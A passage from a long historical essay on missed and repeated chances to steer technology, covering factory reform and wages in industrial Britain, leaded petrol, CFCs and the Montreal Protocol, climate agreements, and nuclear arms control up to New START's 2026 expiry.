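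Public health fits the many-chances view better than factory reform does. Each town could act separately, and the Keynes Fund's summary of research on public health investments notes that towns responded differently. A council that had done nothing in 1850 could look at its neighbour's waterworks in 1860 and decide to act. It could even succeed with the wrong theory of disease. Edwin Chadwick, the civil servant who led the sanitary campaign, believed that foul air caused disease. This belief rightly led him to want sewage removed from the streets, but it also left him content to flush it into the Thames, which supplied some of London's drinking water.

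### Countermovement or growth

Polanyi counted all these laws as part of the countermovement, his name for the protective side of the double movement. He argued that British governments had deliberately created a market in which labour was sold like any other commodity, especially through the Poor Law of 1834, which cut relief for people who could work but had no job. The protection that followed was, in his view, unplanned.

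Chadwick fits this account surprisingly well. He believed in markets but kept finding problems that he thought only the state could solve. He helped design the Poor Law of 1834, but he had also worked on the Factory Act of 1833, and he later campaigned for sewers.

If Polanyi is right, a society that missed one chance to protect people could expect another, because the harm would keep producing new demands for protection. But his theory doesn't predict when protection will arrive. A countermovement that took five years would confirm it, and so would one that took fifty, even though the extra 45 years would cover most of a person's working life.

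Many economists instead credit economic growth for the decline in child labour. The economic historian Clark Nardinelli, quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2023), concluded that new technology reduced employers' demand for children and rising incomes reduced families' need to send them to work. In his view, the Factory Acts "did not cause the long-term decline in child labor". Tuttle, who has also studied child labour in the period, finds it fairly convincing that the laws did little to deter anyone, because fines were small compared with what a child could earn for an employer or a family.

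The records from Quarry Bank and the Strutt mills count against part of this argument. Both firms used advanced machinery and went on hiring children. Better spinning frames at Quarry Bank had eliminated children's jobs in one process by 1851, but the mill still employed 36 children half-time in winding, carding and another kind of spinning. Research by You and Tertzakian also found no sign of a large decline in child labour before 1833, so Parliament was probably not just ratifying a change that had already happened through the market.

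Nardinelli's own timeline is consistent with the law having had an effect too. He thought that child labour in textiles rose again after 1860, until compulsory schooling stopped it in the 1880s. (The Strutt records instead show a fall in the 1860s.) The most plausible explanation combines growth and law. Higher wages let more parents manage without a child's earnings, which made it easier for Parliament to require all parents to do so. On that view, growth determined roughly when reform could succeed on a large scale, and reformers could bring it forward by some years, though probably not by fifty.

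### Wages and output

Workers cared about pay as well as hours, and economic historians still disagree about how far pay lagged behind output. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, estimated that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while average real wages (what pay could buy) rose by only 12%. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. He named the earlier period after Friedrich Engels, who had described English industrialists growing rich while their workers stayed poor.

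Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, found that Allen's output figure was too high and listed several rival wage estimates. The 12% came from the historian Charles Feinstein. Allen had combined Feinstein's pay figures with his own price index. Gregory Clark and, separately, Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf had built new wage series.

| Estimate | Rise, 1780–1840 |
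|---|---:|
| Output per worker, Allen | 46% |
| Output per worker, Crafts | about 39% |
| Real wages, Feinstein | 12% |
| Real wages, Feinstein's pay and Allen's prices | 18% |
| Real wages, Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Real wages, Clark | 46.5% |

Clark's figures show no lag. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer the higher wage estimates, but he still rejects the idea that employers gained at workers' expense. He calculates that labour's share of national income rose slightly, from 55.8% in 1800 to 60.2% in 1860. The share going to profits also rose, mostly because the share going to landowners' rents fell.

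Wages can fall behind output even if workers keep the same share of the income. In an invented example, a mill worker makes 100 yards of cloth a week, which sells for 100 pence, and earns 50 pence. A better machine raises output to 125 yards, but competition cuts the price, so the week's cloth still sells for 100 pence. The worker still earns half of that, 50 pence. If rent and bread cost the same, the worker is hardly better off, although output has risen by a quarter. The people who bought the cloth have gained, and many of Britain's customers lived abroad. Crafts reports that the prices of British exports fell by over 40% relative to those of imports between 1801 and 1840.

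He also points out that Britain's population was growing very fast. He estimates that if population growth had affected wages as it did in earlier centuries, real wages would have fallen by about a quarter between 1770 and 1820. Instead, they rose by 11.6%. Crafts (2021), in *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution*, suggests that slow wage growth may therefore have been a good outcome. Allen (2021), in *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market*, still describes the average real wage from 1770 to 1840 as flat, with growing inequality between workers.

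This argument has become part of the debate about AI. *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI*, published by ITIF, an American think tank that favours faster innovation, calls the story of a fifty-year wait for higher wages contested at best. That is fair, but the paper also cites the stability of labour's share of income as evidence against the story. Crafts's own figures show that this share can be stable while workers gain very slowly.

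The workers who lost most also fared much worse than the averages suggest. Handloom weavers in the cotton industry earned about 240 pence a week in 1806 and less than 100 by 1820, according to Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?*. The economist David Ricardo had believed that machines would not hurt workers, partly because many home spinners displaced by earlier machines had found work weaving. But when power looms displaced the weavers, they had no similar trade to join. Ricardo admitted his mistake in 1821. He had drawn his conclusion from one stage of a slow transition, and it did not hold in the next.

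Parliament could have shared the gains more widely by repealing the Corn Laws, which taxed imported grain, well before 1846. Ricardo was among those who urged repeal, which would have lowered the price of bread. Allen doubts that such policies mattered much to the overall pattern. In his model, new technology raised profits, employers invested them, and this investment eventually raised wages. If so, an early attempt to redirect profits into wages might have delayed the later growth in pay. The IMF is more hopeful about the present, since governments now have policy tools they lacked in the early nineteenth century.

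### Coal

Nobody in this period tried to steer Britain away from fossil fuel, because hardly anyone could see a reason to. People complained about smoke, and Parliament passed some weak laws against it. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons warned that Britain would run short of cheap coal. William Gladstone, then chancellor of the exchequer, took the warning seriously and proposed paying off some of the national debt while the country was still rich, but he did not propose using less coal.

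The physicist John Tyndall had shown a few years earlier that carbon dioxide absorbs heat, but Victorian ministers had no evidence that burning coal would do serious harm to the climate. Nobody who could have acted had a reason to, so there was no real chance to change course. Yet dependence on fossil fuel may be the industrial change that matters most to people now.

### How long a view to take

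A child who started work in a mill at nine in 1802 was forty when Parliament created the first factory inspectors, and fifty-four when it passed the ten-hours law. The long, messy transition brought no useful correction for that child. The child's grandchildren had a shorter working day, some schooling and, eventually and in some towns, clean water. Reformers deliberately brought about much of this improvement. Over seventy or eighty years, then, industrial Britain gives the many-chances view fair support on working conditions and public health, but much less on pay.

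Garfinkel's doubts are harder to answer over a span of two and a half centuries. Britain's factory laws became models for other countries, as Innes notes, and governments still inspect workplaces. But those countries were industrialising too, and most would probably have passed similar laws before long. An Englishman in 1780 who devoted his life to factory reform might have spared thousands of children some years of twelve-hour days, but it is much harder to name anything about the present that is different because of him.

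## Case history: leaded petrol, the ozone layer and the climate

Victorian ministers had no warning that burning coal could change the climate. Later governments received warnings about three harms that built up slowly: global warming, lead poisoning from petrol and damage to the ozone layer.

Leaded petrol and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer both came from the work of Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors. In 1921 he found that a lead compound stopped car engines from knocking, and in 1928 he led the team that developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as refrigerants. The United States ended almost all CFC production and banned leaded petrol for road vehicles at the start of 1996. This was 21 years after the first serious warning about CFCs and 71 years after the first about leaded petrol.

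### Leaded petrol

A little tetraethyl lead in petrol prevents knocking. Knocking happens when part of the fuel in a cylinder ignites at the wrong moment, which wastes power and can damage the engine. Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous when the additive went on sale in 1923. The following year, GM and Standard Oil of New Jersey founded the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation to sell it under a name that didn't mention lead.

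In October 1924, men making the additive at Standard Oil's Bayway refinery in New Jersey began to hallucinate. Five died and more than thirty others fell ill. Workers also died at other plants. At a press conference Midgley washed his hands in the additive and inhaled its vapour, although he had gone to Florida the year before to recover from lead poisoning. New York City and several other places banned leaded petrol, and Ethyl suspended sales in May 1925.

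This was a real chance to change course, because leaded petrol had been on sale for just over two years and refiners had other ways to reduce knocking. One was to blend petrol with alcohol, which Midgley had once recommended but GM could not patent.

The US Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, held a one-day conference that month. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, worried more about city streets than refineries. He predicted that the poisoning would come on so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed. The situation he described is close to Collingridge's dilemma, in which people learn about a harm only when it has become hard to prevent, although Henderson himself already knew about this one.

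Cumming appointed seven experts, who examined 252 men, mainly drivers and garage workers. They reported in January 1926 that they saw "no good grounds" for a ban. None of the men could have worked with leaded petrol for more than about three years, and the experts warned that longer exposure might give a different result. They asked the government to continue the research, but it left that to the industry.

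For the next four decades, the companies that made and sold the additive paid for most of the research on its safety. Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical adviser, ran a laboratory at the University of Cincinnati with their money. He found lead in people who had never worked with it and concluded that some lead in the body was natural. He also held that it did no harm below about 80 micrograms per 100 millilitres of blood. American health officials now follow up any young child whose level is above 3.5. In 1959 the Surgeon General agreed to let Ethyl put more lead in each gallon of petrol.

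Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, came across the problem when lead from the surroundings kept contaminating the meteorite samples he was using to date the Earth. In the early 1960s he and a colleague found far more lead in surface seawater than in deep water, which pointed to recent pollution. In 1965 he argued that Americans typically carried about a hundred times the natural amount of lead. Kehoe had measured typical levels and described them as natural. Patterson lost research funding from the oil industry, and a national panel on airborne lead left him out in 1971.

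Even then, the fight against smog did as much to remove the lead as concern about poisoning did. The Clean Air Act of 1970 forced car makers to cut exhaust emissions, and they chose catalytic converters, which are ruined by lead. GM, which had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, now wanted unleaded petrol. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required larger filling stations to sell it from 1974 and separately ordered refiners to cut lead to protect health. Ethyl sued and narrowly lost in 1976. Surveys then showed lead in Americans' blood falling along with lead in their petrol, and in the mid-1980s the EPA cut the limit on lead in petrol by about 90%. Average blood lead fell by 78% between the late 1970s and about 1990.

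Other countries took longer. Innospec, the last large producer of the additive, admitted in 2010 to bribing Indonesian officials to keep the country buying it. In July 2021, Algeria became the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars.

Michael McFarland, Matt Hauer and Aaron Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimated that lead had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by an average of 2.6 points, or about 824 million points in total. They had no national blood surveys from before 1976, so they estimated earlier exposure from petrol sales. Some of the lead came from paint and pipes. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) has estimated that ending leaded petrol prevents more than 1.2 million premature deaths a year. Both figures are rough, but the harm would have to be much smaller for the 1926 decision to look reasonable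 in retrospect.

### CFCs and the hole over Antarctica

CFCs began as a safety measure. Refrigerators in the 1920s used gases such as ammonia and methyl chloride, and leaks sometimes killed people. CFCs did not burn and were hardly toxic, and for more than forty years nobody had a good reason to worry about them.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out what happened to CFCs after they escaped. The gases are so stable that they drift up into the stratosphere intact. Ultraviolet light there breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms, which destroy ozone in two steps:

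Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine comes out of the second step unchanged and can start again, so a single atom may destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules. The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause more skin cancer and damage crops.

Before anyone had measured any loss of ozone, many Americans stopped buying spray cans, then the largest use of CFCs, and the US government banned most CFC aerosols in 1978. Manufacturers switched easily because other propellants were cheaper. Other uses proved harder to cut. The EPA proposed limits on them in 1980, but the next administration didn't pursue them. New models predicted smaller ozone losses, and DuPont cut back its search for substitutes. By the early 1980s, other uses were offsetting the reduction from aerosols, and world production was rising again.

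In May 1985 Joe Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by roughly 40% since the 1970s. No model had predicted anything like it. Two months earlier, governments had signed a convention in Vienna that committed them to little more than research. They adopted the Montreal Protocol, which limited production and use of CFCs, on 16 September 1987, when aircraft were still collecting the measurements that would settle whether CFCs had caused the ozone loss.

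### A treaty designed for revision

The Montreal Protocol, as signed in 1987, would not have saved the ozone layer. It required richer countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century and gave poorer countries ten more years. But halving emissions of a long-lived gas doesn't stop it from building up. Suppose the air holds 2,000 units of a gas, 1% of which breaks down each year, and factories emit 100 units a year. The total grows by 80 units a year. If the factories halve their emissions, it still grows by 30 units a year. To stop the growth, they must cut emissions by 80%, to 20 units a year.

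The negotiators expected to revise their terms and wrote a procedure for doing so. Panels of scientists and engineers must report at least every four years. The parties can then tighten the limits on a chemical already on the list through an "adjustment". They try to reach consensus, but a two-thirds vote is enough if it includes majorities of both developing and developed countries. An adjustment binds every party without ratification, including those that voted against it. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it, as is true of most changes to arms control treaties. The parties also agreed to restrict trade in CFCs with countries outside the Protocol, which gave those countries a reason to join.

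The parties used these powers repeatedly. The dates below are for richer countries.

| Meeting | Main change |
|---|---|
| London, 1990 | End CFC production by 2000, with a fund to help poorer countries comply |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Bring that date forward to 1996, and limit HCFCs, the first substitutes |
| Montreal, 2007 | End most use of HCFCs in 2020, ten years sooner than planned |
| Kigali, 2016 | Reduce HFCs, the next substitutes |

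HCFCs damage ozone less than CFCs do. HFCs don't damage it appreciably, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. The parties therefore corrected their own solution twice. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that almost all parties have met their first targets for HFCs, and that world production peaked in 2023 and fell the next year. This is the best example so far of the learning by small steps that Popper and Lindblom hoped for.

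The Protocol's hardest test was cheating. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) reported that the concentration of CFC-11 in the air, once common in insulating foam, was falling only half as fast as it had before 2012. Emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year while countries were reporting almost no production, so somebody was evidently making it illegally. Investigators from a campaign group found foam makers in China who admitted using it. A team led by Matthew Rigby then used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40% to 60% of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and by 2019 global emissions were back near their earlier level.

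This worked partly because two monitoring stations happened to be downwind. In much of Africa or South America, an illegal factory might have taken years to locate. At their meeting in November 2026, the parties discussed new stations in regions with poor coverage but could not agree on the arrangements, according to the Ozone Secretariat. They also failed to agree on measures against illegal trade. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports that the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) warns that the ability to track the ozone layer's recovery is disappearing.

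The parties have been slower to correct an exemption in the original rules. Manufacturers may still use ozone-depleting chemicals as feedstocks, meaning raw materials for other products. As Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) explain, negotiators wrongly assumed that only 0.5% of these chemicals would escape and that production would decline. Scientific Frontline's *Industrial chemicals delay recovery of the ozone layer* (2026) puts the resulting delay in the ozone layer's recovery at about seven years. The parties postponed a decision on feedstocks in November 2025, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025).

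The 2022 scientific assessment projected that, if current policies stayed in place, ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 in the rest of the world. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* repeats these dates and reports that ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen by about a third since their peak around 2000, relative to the level before the hole appeared. The full 2026 assessment is due at the end of the year.

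The size of the ozone hole in a single year is weak evidence of whether the ozone layer is recovering. The Antarctic hole of 2025 was one of the weakest since 1992 (WMO, 2026), but the hole of 2026 was the seventh largest in 48 years. NOAA (2026) attributes its size to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of wind that traps cold air over Antarctica. NOAA also reports that the hole could have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting substances were still at their peak, and that the layer should still recover later this century. An official with only these two years of data would probably conclude that the treaty had just stopped working.

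### Climate agreements since 1992

Scientists warned about the climate and the ozone layer at about the same time. In 1979 a panel led by the American meteorologist Jule Charney estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C. Governments signed a framework convention in 1992 and agreed in Kyoto in 1997 that richer countries would cut their emissions, though the United States never ratified that agreement. Governments failed to reach a binding deal in Copenhagen in 2009. The Paris Agreement of 2015 aimed to keep warming well below 2°C and to try for 1.5°C, but the United States has since left it twice. Governments have had many chances to steer, and counting the annual climate summits could add dozens more.

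Meanwhile, greenhouse gas emissions kept growing, by an average of 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015 and by 0.8% a year after that, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). They reached the equivalent of 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, more than 50% higher than in 1990. The slowdown began around the time of the Paris Agreement, but it had other possible causes, including cheaper solar power and slower growth in China.

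Projections of future warming have improved more than emissions have. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, projections for this century were around 3 to 3.5°C. UNEP's October 2026 report projects 2.8°C under current policies (Deccan Chronicle, *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges*, 2026) and 2.6°C if countries also keep their pledges (Al-Monitor, *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action*, 2026). A year earlier, UNEP projected 2.3 to 2.5°C if countries fully kept their pledges, so that projection has recently worsened.

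The chance to keep warming from ever exceeding 1.5°C has gone. UNEP calls a larger exceedance "imminent and unavoidable" in a summary reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). In the best remaining scenario, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C and returns to 1.5°C by 2100. That would require a 45% cut in emissions between 2025 and 2035, while current pledges would deliver 11% to 15%.

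UNEP now measures the shortfall against this new scenario, and even the more ambitious pledges leave a gap of 16 billion tonnes in 2035. Against the 1.5°C scenario that UNEP used a year earlier, the gap would have been 25 billion, so more than a third of it disappeared because the goal changed. UNEP is open about the change, and it is sensible to plan for a goal that people can still reach. Regular review led to tighter limits on CFCs, but for the climate it has also shown how much is no longer possible.

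Governments can still limit warming, since every tonne of emissions avoided reduces it a little. Eco-Business' *Countries' climate plans point to 2.6°C* reports UNEP's estimate that each five years of emissions at the current level adds about 0.1°C to peak warming. Governments that missed earlier chances to act can therefore still use later ones, but they can't undo the extra warming unless they remove carbon dioxide from the air on a very large scale.

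### Why the outcomes differed

Visible harm explains at most part of the success on ozone, though people often give it as the reason. The US aerosol ban came seven years before anyone found the hole, although the hole probably did help to get the Protocol signed and strengthened. The harm from leaded petrol was most visible at the start, when newspapers were reporting the deaths of refinery workers, and it led only to a short suspension. Floods and heatwaves are visible too, but they have not produced a comparable treaty.

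Producers' commercial interests mattered more than their number. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, so governments could identify and bargain with them. But even fewer companies made the lead additive, and for decades that made it easier for them to control the research. GM turned against lead when it needed to protect catalytic converters. DuPont began supporting international limits on CFCs in 1986, when it faced a possible American law that would not bind its foreign competitors. It also expected to sell the substitutes. Fossil fuels have thousands of producers, including governments that depend on the revenue, and most of them have no similar way to profit from a ban.

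Good substitutes help, but they can arrive after a rule as well as before it. Alcohol was available in 1925, but that didn't keep lead out of petrol. In 1987 many users of CFCs had no ready replacement. Once they knew that supplies would shrink, they looked harder, and within months the telephone company AT&T was promoting a solvent made partly from orange peel for cleaning circuit boards. Something similar may be happening with energy. Subsidies and targets helped create the market for solar and wind power, which UNEP reports have grown faster since 2015 than even the most optimistic forecasts.

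Cost is the most convincing reason governments have done better on ozone than on the climate. An EPA analysis from the late 1980s put the cost of the Montreal Protocol to the United States at about $21 billion. It valued the benefits at over a trillion dollars even if no other country acted, mainly because of the skin cancer deaths avoided. Many of those deaths lay far in the future, so the exact figure means little. Fossil fuels, by contrast, supply about four-fifths of the world's energy, and a country that cuts its own emissions pays the full cost but shares the benefit with everyone. The limits on CFCs have also done a lot for the climate, because CFCs are greenhouse gases too. The think tank IISD cites an estimate that the Protocol's original measures will avert up to 1°C of warming by 2050. Governments obtained most of that benefit without having to agree on climate policy.

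But cost cannot explain the delay over lead. The EPA's own analysis in 1985 found that the benefits of removing it were well above the costs, and alternatives would not have been ruinously expensive in 1925, when few engines depended on lead. The best explanation is who did the research. For forty years, companies with a financial interest in lead produced most of the evidence on it, while university and government scientists studied ozone and published what they found. Independent research cannot be enough by itself, though, because climate science has had plenty of it and action has still been slow.

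The power to revise a rule is harder to judge, because governments may grant it only when they expect the revisions to cost little. The Paris Agreement also has a timetable, with new pledges every five years and a collective review before each round, but each country sets its own pledge and the others cannot vote to raise it. The big emitters would probably not have signed anything stricter. Even under the Montreal Protocol, the parties have postponed action on feedstocks. Countries also appear to be under-reporting HFC-23, a greenhouse gas, but in 2026 the parties agreed only to encourage voluntary data sharing and ask for more analysis.

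Still, the procedure almost certainly helped protect the ozone layer. In 1987 governments would agree only to halve CFC production. Five years later, with better evidence and substitutes, they were willing to end it within four years, and they could make that binding without a new treaty. The opponents of leaded petrol had no such procedure in 1926. The experts had asked for more research, but nobody had to carry it out, set a date for another decision or explain the lack of one.

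## Case history: the control of nuclear weapons since 1939

People started trying to control nuclear weapons years before the first one existed, but nobody has ever been able to tighten a limit on them by vote, as the parties to the Montreal Protocol can with their limits. Every treaty limit on nuclear weapons has needed the consent of the governments that own them, and several limits have since lapsed.

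### Keeping fission secret

In 1933 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had recently fled the Nazis, had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. If a neutron split an atom and the atom released two more neutrons, these could split two more atoms, and the process would soon release an enormous amount of energy. Szilard realised that this could make a bomb. By 1935 he was proposing that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries show dangerous results only to each other. Leading British physicists disliked secrecy and thought his chain reaction unworkable. (They were right about the versions he then had in mind.)

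In December 1938 chemists in Germany discovered fission, the splitting of uranium by neutrons. Szilard, by now in New York, asked the physicist Enrico Fermi to keep new work on it quiet. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard also wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led a rival group in Paris, that he might later cable to ask for secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, so the French published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

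Szilard then came surprisingly close to succeeding. In March 1939, days after Germany invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia, Fermi accepted a majority vote against publishing and asked the *Physical Review* to hold back his group's paper. Szilard's friends won over Niels Bohr, two prominent British physicists and a group in Washington. Under their plan, authors would still send papers to journals, to get credit for being first, but the journals would not print them.

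Joliot-Curie refused. Weart reports that Joliot-Curie believed in open science, and that he and his colleagues thought a bomb was many years away. They also needed discoveries to attract money for nuclear power, and they doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as they knew, came from two refugees. On 22 April they published a measurement showing that fission released enough neutrons for a chain reaction. A week later, German officials held a secret meeting on fission (Ord 2022, *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*).

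This opportunity lasted only a few months, and any one laboratory could end it. French silence might not have gained much time. According to Ord, three other physicists independently thought of the chain reaction within about a week of one another after news of fission spread.

Publication continued fairly freely for another year. In April 1940, the physicist Gregory Breit proposed a committee to control what American journals printed, according to the official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*. Szilard had more success in this period, persuading Fermi not to publish his finding that graphite could slow neutrons well enough for a reactor, and Louis Turner to withhold a paper on making what we now call plutonium.

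Ord thinks the silence about graphite probably forced Germany to rely on heavy water, which came from a Norwegian plant the Allies could sabotage. But Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, found that Germany's best graphite contained more boron, which absorbs neutrons, than any that Fermi considered. American manufacturers had an unusually pure raw material. German physicists therefore had good reason to reject their graphite, which would still have been too impure if they had read Fermi's paper. Soviet scientists published accurate measurements for graphite in 1940, but the Germans apparently didn't notice.

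Katja Grace studied Szilard's record for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The summary in MIRI's *New report* (2015) concludes that he probably slowed the German nuclear project, but that this may have made little difference because it fell far behind for other reasons. Szilard also helped start the American project. In August 1939 he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt about the possibility of a bomb because they feared Germany would build one first. After the war, Einstein said he would have done nothing if he had known Germany would fail.

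### Few people and little time

The United States built a working bomb six and a half years after the discovery of fission. According to Ord, its government did nothing serious for the first half-year, spent about $15 million over the next three years, and spent more than a hundred times as much in the last three. Anyone who wanted to influence the project while it was small had until the autumn of 1942, and very few people knew it existed.

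A handful of people set the pace of the bomb's development. Lyman Briggs, who ran the early American committee, received a British report on how to build a bomb and filed it away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist working in Britain, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied. He told the physicist Ernest Lawrence about the report's contents, and they pressed the US government to act. Ord thinks individuals may have moved the date of the bomb by a year or more, though he concedes that his list of influential people over-represents those whose influence was easy to see.

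Oliphant made the bomb arrive sooner, but influencing how governments used it was much harder. Roosevelt kept nuclear policy within a small political committee, and Vannevar Bush, who directed wartime research, told the scientists not to discuss it.

Bohr got further than most, putting his case to both Roosevelt and Winston Churchill in 1944. He wanted the Western allies to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it and to begin talks on international control. Roosevelt seemed persuaded, but Churchill rejected the idea outright. Ord points out that telling the Soviets would have given away little, because their spies already had access to the secrets. But Churchill didn't know that, and nobody can say whether Stalin would have done anything but speed up his own programme.

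In June 1945, after Germany's surrender, a committee of Chicago scientists chaired by James Franck warned that a surprise atomic attack on Japan would make an arms race more likely. The Franck Report proposed first demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island. Four senior physicists advising the government considered a demonstration but reluctantly concluded that none was likely to end the war. In July, Szilard and 69 others signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb without first giving Japan the full surrender terms and a chance to accept them. The petition never reached Truman. At Oak Ridge, where workers enriched uranium, the military stopped people from circulating it because it implied that a usable bomb existed, according to the Nuclear Museum.

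Truman could have chosen differently, so the scientists had a chance to influence the outcome. But they could do so only by persuading him, and other people controlled what he read. Although their forecast was good, it did not change the outcome.

### The Baruch plan

Within months of Hiroshima, ideas that had sounded naive became official policy. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, advised by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, proposed that a United Nations authority own the world's uranium and run every dangerous nuclear activity. The authority would spread its plants among countries so that no state would have a great advantage if the arrangement collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs in stages.

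Truman then appointed Bernard Baruch, a financier popular with Congress, to present the plan. In June, Baruch told the UN that it faced a choice "between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005). He had made the plan much tougher. Violators would face swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack, and no country could use its Security Council veto to escape it. The process would begin with a survey of Soviet resources.

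The Soviet Union replied with its own plan, under which the Americans would destroy their bombs within three months and each country would punish its own violators. Neither side could accept the other's terms. In December ten countries voted for Baruch's plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto.

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each have been enough to produce it. The worst difficulty was inspection. Any inspection thorough enough to show the Americans that the Soviets had no secret bomb programme would also have shown them which Soviet factories to attack. The order of the stages was also a problem, because the Soviets would give up their secrets at the start and the Americans would give up their bombs at the end. The Americans could therefore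 learn what they wanted and then withdraw.

Many American officials also saw little need for a deal. In 1944 Bush and his colleague James Conant warned that other countries could catch up within four years. But General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, thought the Soviets lacked good uranium and the skill to use poor ore. One war plan assumed the American monopoly would probably last until 1956. The Soviets tested a bomb in August 1949. Baruch had told the public so often that the veto issue was essential that he could hardly compromise on it. Acheson thought the issue was irrelevant, because a country that broke the treaty would face war whatever the Security Council decided.

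Better negotiators might have avoided some of these mistakes, but probably not the failure. Zaidi and Dafoe think success would have required something like Stalin's death in 1945, a much less expansionist Soviet Union, or equal military power on both sides. Hindsight makes it easy to call a failure overdetermined, and they admit that historians know less about Soviet thinking than American. But Stalin had fully committed to a bomb soon after Hiroshima, before anyone had drafted the plan. In 1946 people had a real chance to get international control discussed and even adopted as American policy, but almost certainly no chance of getting it into force. If there was an opening, it was slim and came in 1944, when Bohr was asking for one.

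The philosopher Bertrand Russell, a lifelong campaigner for peace, called for the United States to use its monopoly to threaten the Soviet Union with war before the Soviets got the bomb. He reasoned that a later war would be far worse. At the end of 1947, American planners had 13 bombs and poor information about where to drop them, and they expected Soviet troops to overrun much of Europe if war came. Such a war would probably have killed millions. Russell was well-intentioned, but it was fortunate that nobody took this chance.

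### From the test ban to the end of New START

The number of bombs grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959. Campaigners turned to smaller aims, and first tried to stop nuclear tests. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded with three times its predicted force and spread fallout over a wide area of the Pacific. Talks on a complete test ban then went on for years but stalled over how many inspections each side would allow. In August 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union settled for banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could detect from a distance.

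The test ban passes on all four questions if its purpose was to reduce fallout. Fallout dropped sharply, and the last atmospheric test, by China, took place in 1980. Many supporters had also hoped the ban would slow the arms race, but testing moved underground, and the United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. Governments signed a complete ban in 1996, but it has never come into force.

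There is a stronger case that the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 changed history. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, in return for access to civil nuclear technology and a promise from the five recognised nuclear powers to pursue disarmament. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, but nine have it today. It is unclear how much of that is due to the treaty, since many countries could rely on an ally's weapons or didn't want the expense. The nuclear powers have also done much less about disarmament than the other countries expected when they signed.

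The two superpowers limited their own arsenals more slowly. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for controls on AI, says the SALT agreements of the 1970s helped make later cuts possible. They may have, but the world's stock of warheads kept growing for fourteen years after the first agreement, to a peak of roughly 70,000 in 1986.

In October 1986 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev met at Reykjavik and came close to agreeing to abolish all their nuclear weapons. Gorbachev insisted that Reagan confine research on missile defence to the laboratory for ten years, and Reagan refused. Even if they had agreed, the two men could not have delivered abolition by themselves. Reagan's allies were alarmed when they heard, and the Senate would have had to approve any treaty.

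The talks still helped produce agreements. Gorbachev soon dropped his condition for one class of weapon, and in 1987 the two countries agreed to scrap all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Larger cuts followed in 1991 and after the Soviet collapse, some by treaty and some by each side acting alone. The world now has about 12,000 warheads, including retired ones awaiting dismantlement, which is more than 80% below the peak. This reduction is the most impressive result in this history, but it depended heavily on the end of the Cold War. Arms negotiators did not bring that about, though they had draft treaties and inspection methods ready when it came.

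Many of those arms controls are no longer in force. The 1987 missile treaty ended in 2019. New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, expired in February 2026, three years after Russia suspended its participation. Russia had offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but the two governments made no binding agreement before the treaty expired. President Trump called instead for a new and better treaty. After New START expired, no treaty limited the two largest nuclear arsenals or provided for inspecting them.

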